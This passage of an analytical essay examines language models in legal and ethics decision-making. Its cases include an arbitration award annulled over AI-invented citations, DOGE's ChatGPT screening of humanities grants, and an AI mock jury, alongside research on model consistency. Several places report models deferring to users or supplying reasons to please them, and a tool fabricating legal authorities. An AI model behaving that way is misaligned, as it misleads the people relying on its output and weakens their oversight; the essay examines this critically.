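| Forecasting football | 0.29 | Not tested |

Mixed groups improved modestly. On the discs, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. The paper also includes effect sizes above 3 for larger crowds, but these compare averages over thousands of random draws from the same answers. Such averages vary very little, which makes the effect look very large.

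In another control, the models saw one another's estimates of the discs without talking. This helped too, but talking helped more (d = 0.24), so the models gained more from the conversation than just seeing the opening estimates, even at seven words a message. The groups' football forecasts were about as accurate as the odds on Polymarket, a betting market, although the models had no news from the year before the tournament.

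However, the best single model (Gemini for the discs and the football, Claude for the papers) beat the mixed group on all three tasks. One would expect this if the weaker models moved towards the strongest one, which would improve on the average without matching the best member. Three copies of the same model have no stronger member to follow. Deferring to whoever seems to know most can be sensible, but it differs from weighing that member's reasons. After the models discussed the papers, their private ratings matched the group's rating exactly for 82 of the 100, which could reflect persuasion or conformity.

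The result still counts against the simplest reading of the martingale theorem. Choi and colleagues extend their theorem to groups whose members differ and find that a measure of the whole group's belief stays level on average. But the mixed groups improved, so their members were probably doing more than counting answers. Choi and colleagues had also tested varied groups, but only by telling copies of one model to play different roles, such as a doctor or a lawyer. In those groups, discussion did slightly better than voting in medicine (84% against 82%) and worse on school mathematics. Copies of one model may have the same blind spots whatever role they play.

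Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested only small models, and stronger ones may behave differently. But their findings suggest that a board would gain little from consulting five copies of the same model. The rules for ethics boards similarly require members to have different backgrounds, in addition to requiring enough members.

### Language models in research ethics review

Researchers often complain that ethics boards are slow and inconsistent. In 2025 Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed building language models specifically for these boards, trained on the relevant literature and on an institution's own records. The models would screen applications, analyse them before the meeting and check new decisions against old ones, but people would still make the important judgments.

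In 2024, Kannan Sridharan and Gowri Sivaramakrishnan asked four general-purpose models to identify the ethical issues in seven case studies. The models answered every question and mostly gave similar answers. With a single prompt, though, they missed some risks to participants and did less well at judging whether a placebo group was acceptable. Further prompts improved their answers, but a board member needs some idea of what is missing to ask a good follow-up question.

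Some institutions reject this kind of help. The European Research Council (ERC) relies on expert panels to choose which research proposals to fund. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026) bars reviewers from asking a model to assess a proposal or to summarise it so they can avoid reading it in full. The ban applies even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer and the proposal stays confidential. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language or look up background on the topic.

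Grant panels judge scientific merit rather than ethics, but the argument applies to both. The ERC treats understanding the whole proposal as a core part of the reviewer's task. This is stricter than the Australian rule in *McQueen*, which lets a minister rely on a good summary. The difference is reasonable because a minister has a department to do the reading, while a funder chooses reviewers for their ability to read proposals themselves.

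Supporters could reply that American ethics boards already take advice from experts who cannot vote, and that a model could have a similar role. If it flagged a drug interaction that everyone had overlooked, the members could discuss it and decide for themselves.

If every member reads a model's report before the meeting, they might all form the same first impression and raise the same concerns, despite their different backgrounds. Members could reduce this risk by writing down their own concerns before opening the report. A model trained on a board's past decisions might also repeat the board's habits, good and bad. Checking new decisions against old ones would make the board more consistent, but not necessarily right more often.

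### A jury of three chatbots

In October 2025 the University of North Carolina's law school went further and had three language models serve as the jury in a mock trial. Law professor Joseph Kennedy based the trial on a juvenile case he had defended. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the charge against the fictional Henry Justus, a 17-year-old Black student. Another student had demanded money from a white 15-year-old while Justus stood nearby. The prosecution argued that Justus's size and position helped the other student commit the robbery. Justus testified that he never moved towards the victim and knew nothing about a robbery.

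Law students argued the case live, and the organisers fed a text version to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction because the victim had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude favoured acquittal because merely being present did not prove that Justus shared the robber's intent. Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit, and ChatGPT now called the evidence of shared intent ambiguous.

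In the real case, the judge convicted quickly and an appeals court upheld the conviction. The contrast is weak evidence that either the judge or the models got it wrong, because students played the witnesses, a judge rather than a jury decided the original case, and the law school describes only one run of the mock trial.

ChatGPT's change of mind is also hard to interpret. It ended up relying on Claude's argument, which is what should happen when one juror persuades another. But models also give way to challenges that contain no argument. The organisers could have rerun the discussion with Claude arguing equally well for conviction, to see whether ChatGPT was responding to the evidence or just agreeing with Claude.

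Two professors on a panel after the trial had deeper objections. Eisha Jain, a law professor, said that real jurors draw on their own lives, such as the decisions they made at 15, whereas the models exchanged legal arguments. She also doubted that a model would consider jury nullification, which is when jurors acquit despite the evidence because they think the case should never have come to court. The "Blind Refusal" experiment gives her doubt some support, since several models defended rules that deserved an exception. A model might learn to make such exceptions, but it is not a citizen, and nullification is a way for citizens to check their government.

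The philosopher Matthew Kotzen noticed that models reported confidence of about 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. If that meant a 55% chance of guilt, they should have voted to acquit, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. People can get this standard wrong too, but Kotzen also doubted that the models had any representation of the world that such a number could measure.

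Kennedy opposes AI jurors because he thinks people whose liberty is at stake want and need other people to judge them. But he points out that most American defendants take a plea bargain and never get a jury, so for them the alternative to an AI trial may be no trial.

Before the trial began, the defence asked Kennedy, who was acting as judge, to dismiss the case, arguing that the Constitution guarantees an "impartial and human jury". Kennedy refused, relying on an imaginary 2035 statute that allowed AI jurors. The Sixth Amendment guarantees only an impartial jury, presumably because people in 1791 took it for granted that jurors would be human.

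## Who must make the decision

Suppose three retired judges take an interest in the nurse's case. They read the whole file, hear both sides, argue for a day and write careful reasons for revoking the licence. Their order has no legal effect, because the law gives the decision to the nursing board. The board's chair could not make the order valid by signing it unread, because the board would then have let outsiders make its decision.

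### The one who decides must hear

The best-known statement of this rule is "The one who decides must hear," which Chief Justice Hughes wrote in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), five years before the Supreme Court shielded the Secretary of Agriculture from questions about his thinking. The case concerned fees at the Kansas City Stockyards. The market agencies alleged that an acting secretary had heard their oral argument, and that the Secretary had then set the fees without hearing or reading any of the evidence. The Court held that if this was true, the agencies had not received the hearing that the law promised them.

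The rule still lets decision-makers rely on others to gather and condense the evidence. Hughes allowed an examiner to take the evidence and subordinates to sift it, as long as the Secretary himself considered the result. The Secretary later testified that he had dipped into the bulky record from time to time and read the agencies' briefs at home, and the Court did not fault him for that. Australian ministers can likewise rely on an accurate summary.

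Under a related maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone with a statutory power may not delegate it without permission. The English Court of Appeal allowed ministers to act through officials in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), holding that an official's decision to requisition a food factory counted as the minister's own. The court reasoned that ministers could not make every decision personally, and that a minister who left an important matter to someone unsuitable would have to answer for it in Parliament.

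A language model fits neither arrangement neatly. It can sift evidence, as the Secretary's subordinates did, but it can also write the whole decision. Nor is it an official for whom a minister answers in the usual way.

### An award with invented authorities

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerns a care home that claimed about $1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for the time between signing its contracts in August 2019 and receiving its first resident in July 2022. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. The contract allowed only 90 days to send formal notice of the dispute, but the home's trade association did not send it until August 2024.

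The two sides chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim as too late. In his own reasoning, he cited five authorities: an article by a legal scholar, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award. None of them existed, and the reference numbers he gave for the judgments belonged to unrelated cases.

A Quebec court can annul an arbitration award if the arbitrator departed from the agreed procedure in a way that matters, but not merely because the award is wrong. Justice Sheehan held that Jeanniot had departed from it in this way. The parties had chosen him to decide, which includes writing the reasons, because decision-makers often discover that a first impression was mistaken only when they try to justify it in writing. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so they may not discuss the outcome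 with outsiders. They may use clerks, research assistants and translators if they keep responsibility for the reasons. Since every legal source he cited was fictitious, Sheehan thought it "inevitable" to conclude that Jeanniot had delegated his authority. He annulled the award in April 2026 and told the parties to pick a new arbitrator. No state court seems to have annulled an award drafted by AI before, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

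Jeanniot has disputed that description. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, he told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he had drafted the award himself, based on his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted that he had not checked those authorities.

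The invented citations don't contradict Jeanniot's account. They prove that he failed to check the tool's output, but not that the tool decided the case. The Supreme Court of Canada was more generous in *Cojocaru*, where it presumed that a judge who had copied most of his judgment from one side had considered the issues. However, the other side had been able to answer the arguments he copied, and nobody had a chance to answer Jeanniot's cases. Sheehan also gave a better reason for annulling the award, which holds even if Jeanniot's account is true. An arbitrator who had looked up the cases and found nothing might have reconsidered his position.

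Jeanniot might also have found a real authority. Sheehan cited a 2012 appeal judgment that enforced a 120-day contractual deadline for giving notice of a claim. If Jeanniot had deleted the invented authorities and relied on that judgment, the award would probably have survived, even if he was wrong about the law. Sheehan added that an award might also survive if the arbitrator had used AI only minimally or on a less significant issue.

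### A judge who asked ChatGPT afterwards

Jeanniot says that he decided first and consulted AI second. A Colombian judge worked in the same order, and his ruling stood.

The Constitutional Court of Colombia's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) gives the claimant the pseudonym Blanca to protect her family's privacy. She was a single mother in extreme poverty who wanted her health insurer to waive the fees for her autistic son's treatment and pay for his transport to therapy. A local court ruled largely in her favour. In January 2023 a second judge upheld that decision and included in his judgment questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers.

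Colombians have a right to their "natural judge", the judge whom the law appoints to hear their case. The Constitutional Court therefore asked whether a judge or an AI had decided the appeal, and whether the reasons were sound or a product of AI's inventions and biases. It found no breach of due process. Before he announced that he would consult ChatGPT, the judge had stated his position, set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. The Court also found that he had not been fully transparent or responsible in using ChatGPT, though he had kept the boy's personal data out of his questions.

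The Constitutional Court also laid down twelve principles for judges who use AI, including that AI must not replace human rationality. The court mentioned the risk of invented or discriminatory answers, but its main reason was that due process requires independent judges, whom it regards as an irreplaceable guarantee of democracy. On that view, a judge who adopts a machine's conclusion gives up the independence that the office exists to protect, even if the conclusion is good.

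The principle is clearer than the test the court used to apply it. The court inferred the order of events from the order of the paragraphs in the judgment, but a judge can consult ChatGPT first and still write the judgment in the traditional order. The times recorded in the chat would be better evidence. According to press reports from 2023, one of the judge's questions to ChatGPT was whether an autistic child is exempt from paying fees for therapy, which was the main issue in the appeal. He had little reason to ask this unless the answer could have changed his mind, in which case he had not finished deciding. The test favours a judge who adds AI output to a decision already made over one who consults AI early, checks the output and then thinks the case through.

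### Fourteen hundred cancelled grants

A dispute over research grants in the United States raised the question of who must decide more starkly. Congress gave the chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) the power to award humanities grants, but the chair must normally wait for advice from a council of private citizens. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed how this happened.

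Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the process for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body within the president's office. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated the grants for any connection to DEI. Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT more than 1,100 short project descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no and explain why in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

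ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes, and for a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, which it said promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had picked up what the officials wanted and supplied reasons to please them. That is possible, since models readily defer to users, but the words "at all" set such a low bar for a yes that they alone may explain the answers.

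The acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He asked DOGE to spare some of the grants but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision", and the two men rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed his name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald later testified that he had made the final decision, but McMahon found that the documents overwhelmingly showed otherwise.

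In May 2026 McMahon ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to choose which grants to end. She also held that the government had violated the Constitution by penalising viewpoints and by sorting grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse the government (quoted in Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). Fox had in any case endorsed ChatGPT's answers. When lawyers asked him why a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, he testified that it was "focused on a singular race".

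To end a grant lawfully, the chair would have had to decide for himself, on a ground the statute recognises, such as the recipient's failure to carry out the project's purposes. The constitutional violations would have been just as serious if he had chosen the same grants himself. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants.

Her ruling may not be final. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that the government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August.

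### Arbitration by consent

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, another American case, a customer of the video-game company Valve asked a federal court to throw out an arbitrator's award that he believed AI had written. His petition relied partly on ChatGPT's opinion that a passage in the award looked machine-made. That is much weaker evidence than a citation to a case that doesn't exist, because anyone can check a citation. A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* explains that the court dismissed the petition on jurisdictional grounds without evaluating the claim about AI.

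The American Arbitration Association tells the parties about its AI arbitrator from the start and requires their consent, which avoids the problem of secret use. The system, launched in November 2025, handles construction disputes that depend on documents. Developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Dominic Sinnott's article for the law firm Gowling WLG. The parties upload their submissions and evidence, the system summarises each side's arguments, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate. According to Akin's *International Arbitration*, the system then assesses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

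Jeanniot's award did not stand because he departed from the procedure that the parties had agreed on. That ground does not apply here, because the parties have consented to an AI draft as part of the procedure. Asking them to confirm the summaries also improves on ordinary practice, since few litigants learn before the ruling whether the judge has understood their case.

The human review is harder to assess. HSF Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025) points out that the review protects the parties only if the arbitrator examines the underlying material rather than just following the draft. But a thorough examination takes time, and the service's main attraction is that it saves time. The arbitrator also sees a finished award before forming a view, so the draft could anchor their judgment.

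Professional guidance is stricter. The law firm Aceris Law reports that the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators advises tribunals not to hand legal analysis, or the application of law to facts, to AI where it could influence the decision. The American service hands over almost exactly this work and relies on the review to compensate. In some countries, the parties could not agree to remove the human altogether. Mayer Brown notes that French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, and K&L Gates' *Arbitration and AI* (2025) mentions similar rules in several other jurisdictions.

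Public bodies cannot solve the problem through consent either. A builder and a supplier can choose how to settle a dispute, but the nurse did not choose the nursing board and cannot take the case elsewhere.

### What flawless reasoning would cure

People who object to an AI-made decision may mean that nobody checked the output, that nobody with authority decided, or that no human decided. Critics often run these complaints together, though they can come apart:

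| Dispute | Did anyone check the output? | Did the authorised person decide? | Did a human decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec award | No | The court found that he delegated the decision; he says he made it | Also disputed |
| Colombian appeal | The court found shortcomings | Yes | Yes |
| Humanities grants | The chair found mistakes, but DOGE overruled him | No | Yes, but without authority |

If a model never invented a case, never missed a relevant fact and always gave the true reasons for a legally correct result, most of the complaint about checking would disappear. If Jeanniot's tool had returned real judgments that supported his award, the other side would have had no evidence against him. He would still have been careless to trust it without checking, unless somebody had already shown that it was reliable. We use calculators without checking their answers because other people have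 tested them.

Even flawless reasoning would not answer the complaint that DOGE lacked authority. If a perfect classifier had given Fox an accurate list of the grants whose viewpoints his superiors disliked, DOGE would still have had no power to cancel them. Only the law can grant authority. A legislature can do so by providing that a program's output counts as an official's decision, but no statute could have authorised the government to punish viewpoints.

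By definition, better reasoning cannot turn a machine's decision into a human one, and a person's signature may not either. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides whether to grant the loan. The problem in *Pintarich* was similar, since an official sent out a computer-written letter without having decided anything.

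Whether a decision can be made without a human depends on why the law requires a human decision-maker. If the purpose is accuracy, a flawless model would remove the objection. The Colombian principle protects judicial independence, so it would apply even to a flawless model.

These complaints have different remedies, so it matters which one a court accepts. Sheehan treated a failure to check as proof of delegation. Arbitrators who read his judgment may conclude that they only need to verify their citations, but a model could write an entire award in which every citation is real.

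### Someone who can answer for it

Frank Pasquale gives the fullest argument for human decision-makers in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019). He accepts that software can handle work in which both the facts and the rules are clear. But he sees due process as one person hearing another, and he thinks appeals and intelligible explanations also depend on communication between people, which software cannot replace. In his view, a responsible person must put the reasons for a decision into words to keep a legal system accountable.

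In the humanities case, Fox had to explain under oath why he thought a history of racial violence counted as DEI, and McMahon used his answer against the government. ChatGPT's one-line reasons were also in the record, but only a person could confirm that the government had meant to act on them. Courts usually protect officials from such questioning. McMahon ordered the government to make the officials available for questioning and hand over more evidence after it first produced just 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT.

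One reply to Pasquale is that whoever chooses to use a machine can answer for it. McMahon's phrase "chosen instrument" supports this, as do Australian laws that make a minister or agency head responsible for a program's decisions. However, an agency head who has never seen the nurse's file cannot explain the result, though they can apologise for it and perhaps reverse it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in such positions "moral crumple zones" (2019), because they take the blame for systems they had little control over. A human arbitrator who has an hour to approve a long AI draft could become one.

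Another reply is that human decision-makers often answer for very little. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not sue for damages against an Indiana judge who had approved her mother's request to sterilise her when she was 15. He had held no hearing, and the girl had believed that she was having her appendix removed. Jurors do not have to give reasons for their verdicts. If an unexplained verdict can be legitimate, then not every legitimate judgment needs a person who explains it. Pasquale could answer that jurors are citizens under the same law as the defendant, but that argument is about membership of a community, not about answering for decisions.

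The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), would be willing to let an AI decide cases if expert evaluators found its written opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision-maker, since humans can also be biased and opaque. He suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

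Earlier evidence shows a weakness in Volokh's test, since a persuasive opinion need not contain the reasons that produced the result. Huq's proposal is better, but someone still has to hear complaints that the machine is badly calibrated. Pasquale's argument is most convincing at that stage, though it gives a good reason to have a person only if that person can study the case, explain the outcome and change it, rather than just sign it.

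### How people judge decisions made by AI

Experiments can test one part of Pasquale's case, his worry that automation will reduce public trust in the law. In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked having machines make moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war. They disliked it even when the decision turned out well, apparently because they believed that machines cannot fully think or feel. They objected less if the machine only advised a human.

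How people judge algorithmic decisions depends on the type of decision. In Min Kyung Lee's 2018 study, people thought managers and algorithms were equally fair at scheduling and assigning work, but thought algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) found that people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, although they expected algorithms to be faster and cheaper. Trust in algorithmic judges was especially low in emotionally complex cases, which probably include the nurse's case but not a dispute over a late delivery of bricks.

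Not every study finds a preference for humans. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) asked 958 Dutch people about decisions in health, justice and the media. Respondents often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, and sometimes higher.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports the most useful experiments for courts. Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than otherwise identical ones before an AI. But the gap had more to do with how accurate and thorough they expected the decision to be than with warmth or other distinctively human qualities. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand, and participants rated some AI proceedings as highly as human ones.

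This counts against the claim that only a person can make people feel they have had a fair hearing, but it doesn't show that the AI hearing was fair. An agency could raise its ratings by adding a hearing that had no effect on the result, just as a board can listen politely to a nurse after it has made up its mind. Most of these studies also predate the widespread use of language models, and the participants read about imaginary cases in which they had nothing to lose.

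The American Arbitration Association could collect better evidence, because real parties check its system's summaries and then win or lose money. It could ask them whether they felt heard, both when they confirm the summary and again after the award. The losers' answers would be the most informative.

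## Whether probabilistic and deliberative are opposites

Some critics would reject the nursing board's model without testing it, because they think it only predicts words and that a machine built for prediction cannot deliberate. In guidance first published in December 2023, the judiciary of England and Wales warns judges that a chatbot produces the combination of words it predicts to be most likely, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer. That warning is only about accuracy, but two recent academic works draw a deeper contrast between prediction and deliberation.

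### Prediction and the look of reasoning

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, call language models "at heart prediction machines", but their main argument is about judging. They argue that a judgment has authority because a judge worked forward in good faith from the law and the evidence to a conclusion, and that the written opinion is only a sign of this. It used to be a good sign, since few people could write a cogent opinion without thinking about the case, but a language model can now produce one by a very different process. They imagine a judge who lets a pet octopus pick the winner by choosing between two boxes of food, then writes a flawless opinion. The opinion would lose its authority once people learned how the case was decided.

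However, unlike an octopus, whose choice has nothing to do with the case, a language model computes its answer from the whole case file. The comparison works only if the file influences the answer in ways that have little to do with the merits, and whether it does is an empirical question.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have a stochastic core, meaning one that runs on chance and statistics, and only appear to perform abduction. Abduction is inferring a cause that would explain what you see, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention thick engine oil and a weak battery, then settle on the battery. A mechanic might say the same after comparing the two. On this account, the model names the battery without comparing them, because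 people's explanations of this problem usually name it, and settles on one cause because those explanations usually end that way.

This account also fits some typical failures. A model that reproduces the form of an explanation will tend to offer one even when a careful person would ask for more information. If a broken leg made the nurse miss a drug test, the model might write that the nurse had relapsed, because that is the usual explanation in such stories.

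But it is hard to see how a model's performance could count against the account. Floridi and colleagues treat failures on reworded puzzles as evidence that models don't reason, and they suspect that models that outperform people have learned the patterns from examples. Their stronger point is that a model without extra tools can't check its explanations against the world, as a mechanic can by testing the battery. A board that decides a case from the documents alone has much the same limit, although it can ask for more evidence.

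### Four meanings of "probabilistic"

People who call language models probabilistic may mean any of four things:

- Developers train them to predict text.
- They compute a probability for every possible next token.
- The program usually picks among those tokens at random.
- Their answers can vary with details that should make no difference.

Training a model to predict text does affect how it answers. In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. A model could similarly favour the usual outcome in theft cases and miss what is unusual about this nurse.

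Still, knowing what a model was trained to do does not tell us how it does it. One good way to predict the last line of a sum is to do the sum, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did something like that when adding 36 and 59. Predicting how a careful judgment ends might likewise require some grasp of which arguments are stronger. Developers also reward reasoning models for correct answers, not just likely text. Floridi and colleagues reply that these models still complete text token by token. They do, but that does not explain what determines the answer.

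Computing probabilities doesn't rule out deliberation either. A board member who gives the nurse a 70% chance of staying off drugs may be reasoning well. But a language model's probabilities are about words. Grimmelmann and colleagues show this with a divorce case in which millions of dollars depended on whether the wife's first or second filing marked the end of the marriage under a prenuptial agreement. One OpenAI model gave "second" a probability of about 95% as the next word in its answer. A later model gave "first" twice the probability of "second" in the phrase "the ___ filing", but gave "second" five times the probability of "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". These figures can't be the model's confidence in a reading of the agreement, because the agreement had not changed.

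For some questions, courts want a prediction about words. American judges often ask how ordinary people understand a term, and Alana Frederick, who clerked for Judge Newsom, regards it as "a good thing" that models are prediction engines, according to Harvard Law School. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), Engel and McAdams ran each question 100 times because they consider the spread of answers better evidence of ordinary meaning than a single "best" one. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o stand in for the 2,835 participants in a survey about what counts as a vehicle, and found no statistically significant difference between its answers and theirs. The survey dates from 2020, so its results may have been in the model's training data.

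Predicting how the board will vote is different from deciding whether the nurse should lose the licence. Even with a perfect forecast, the members would still have to decide how to vote.

### Chance in the nurse's case

Suppose the model answers in one word and, at a temperature of 1, gives "revoke" a probability of 0.7 and "retain" 0.3. The probability that three independent runs agree is

0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37

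so three runs on the same file would disagree almost two-thirds of the time. The board can reduce this by lowering the temperature. Halving it has the effect of squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, which gives "revoke"

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

Three runs would now agree about 61% of the time. The board could also run the model 11 times at the original temperature and take the majority answer, which would be "revoke" about 92% of the time. If the program always took the most likely word, the answer would be "revoke" every time.

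None of these changes adds reasoning. If the model reached 0.7 by weighing the rehabilitation report against the theft, its answer still rests on that weighing after the board removes the random draw. If the 0.7 came from the word "theft" alone, removing the draw won't make the model read the report. The board would also lose information, because it would see "revoke" every time instead of a seven-to-three split over ten runs, which would show that a small change could tip the answer.

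With a reasoning model, the program makes random draws throughout the trace, so chance can affect which arguments come up. The 0.7 is then the share of complete runs that end in "revoke", and the squaring rule no longer holds exactly. Grimmelmann and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated Judge Newsom's questions to ChatGPT about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, and got a no where he had got a yes. If the model's definition of landscaping happened to contain the phrase "ordinary meaning", the ratio of yes to no answers fell by about 30%. If its list of examples began with "such as" instead of "including" or "for example", the ratio rose by about 33%. Chance affects human meetings too, for example through who speaks first, but few people would change their answer because they had said "such as" instead of "including".

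Floridi and colleagues argue that a model remains in effect stochastic even if it always takes the most likely word, because training started from random settings and captured frequencies in text. This is a very broad use of the term, since a judge's views also depend partly on which teachers and cases the judge happened to encounter. They give the example of a man, Jones, who wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to his neighbours but predictable to anyone who saw the coin. Whether a process counts as random can depend on how much the observer knows, so the label is a poor guide to whether the process involves reasoning.

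Removing chance is also harder in practice than in theory. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 hard questions from real cases to leading models of the time, with the temperature at zero. The models sometimes named different winners when given the same text more than once. Tiny rounding differences in a provider's computers can be enough to change the answer to a close question.

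### Why judges may not toss coins

In Rabelais's *Third Book* (1546), Judge Bridlegoose reads all the papers in a case and then decides it by throwing dice. His judgments stand for over 40 years, until his eyesight fails and he misreads the dice. The story is funny because he does everything a judge should except base the decision on what he read.

Real courts have faced the same problem. In *Vaise v Delaval* (1785), two English jurors swore that their divided jury had tossed a coin to decide the verdict. Lord Mansfield called this a serious offence but refused to accept the jurors' own testimony about it. The evidence had to come from someone else, such as a person who had watched through a window.

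Grimmelmann and colleagues list four judges whom American courts have disciplined for tossing coins. Alan Friess, a New York judge, used a coin to choose between jail sentences of 20 days and 30 days. A Michigan judge used one to decide which parent would have the children at Christmas, and a Virginia judge used one to settle a dispute over visits to a child. A Louisiana judge only pretended to decide criminal cases by coin toss.

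Courts object to the coin toss because nothing the defendant said about the ten extra days could have affected the outcome, and because Friess had a duty to decide and left it to the coin. He could lawfully have chosen either sentence, a fair coin has no bias, and courts accept chance when they pick jurors by lot and often when they assign judges, so none of these can be the objection. The Louisiana case adds a concern about appearances, since people who watch a judge toss a coin have no reason to trust the verdict, whatever the judge was really thinking.

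The Christmas case is the hardest, because the parents' claims may have been equally good and the children could not be in two places at once. Some legal scholars think a lottery is the better method in a few such cases. But the judge would first have to work out whether the reasons were balanced, and the parents were entitled to that effort.

A model that samples "revoke" with probability 0.7 resembles a weighted coin. It is better than Friess's coin because the nurse's lawyer can change the weights by adding new evidence to the file. But once the model has set the weights, the draw alone determines whether the nurse loses the licence, so two nurses with the same facts can get different decisions. A court that objects to Friess's coin should also object to that draw. The board can meet this objection by always taking the model's most likely answer.

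### Human judges disagree too

In a 1974 study, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent the same 20 files to 50 federal judges and asked for a sentence in each. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Kevin Clancy and colleagues (1981) gave 208 federal judges 16 imaginary cases, and the judges unanimously agreed to impose prison in only three. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had an 88% chance of winning before one immigration judge and a 5% chance before another.

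Researchers have less evidence on whether a judge would decide the same case the same way twice, because a judge who remembers the case invalidates the test. Examiners are easier to study. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites work by Messer and colleagues in which 28 graders of computing assignments used the same marking guide but barely agreed with one another, and were inconsistent when they re-graded assignments they had already marked.

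Repeated runs of one model usually vary less than this. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated runs produced markedly less diverse answers than different people did. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten exams twice, a week apart, and no exam crossed a grade boundary. The sample is small, but many human examiners would struggle to match that consistency.

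The asylum figures count against the view that chance is what separates machines from judges. If a court assigns applicants to judges at random, chance largely decides who may stay in the country. The law allows this random assignment, even though it forbids judges from choosing a verdict at random.

The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who has had Claude write opinions in real cases, suggests that courts could give an AI judge a "random ideological factor" to replace the diversity of human judges. Grimmelmann and colleagues answer that diversity is valuable because judges approach a case differently, not because they reach different results. This explains why the law treats the random assignment of judges differently from the randomness in a model's output. Two asylum judges may disagree because one gives more weight to gaps in an applicant's story, and the applicant can argue about that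 on appeal. Two runs of a model on the same file differ only because of random draws, which leaves the applicant no disagreement to argue about. Still, this distinction does little for an applicant who drew the 5% judge.

Consistency also has a drawback when a single model handles every case. If the model gives too much weight to missed drug tests, it will do so for every nurse. A rule with no merit can also easily be applied consistently. Grimmelmann and colleagues imagine a court that always reads a text in favour of the party with the longer name. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time but contradicted itself on about 21% of pairs of opposite statements about personality.

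### Does the answer survive a change of wording?

Of the four meanings, varying with irrelevant details counts most directly against deliberation, and it need not involve probability. A program with no randomness could answer "revoke" when the clerk asks "revoke or retain?" and "retain" when the clerk asks "retain or revoke?"

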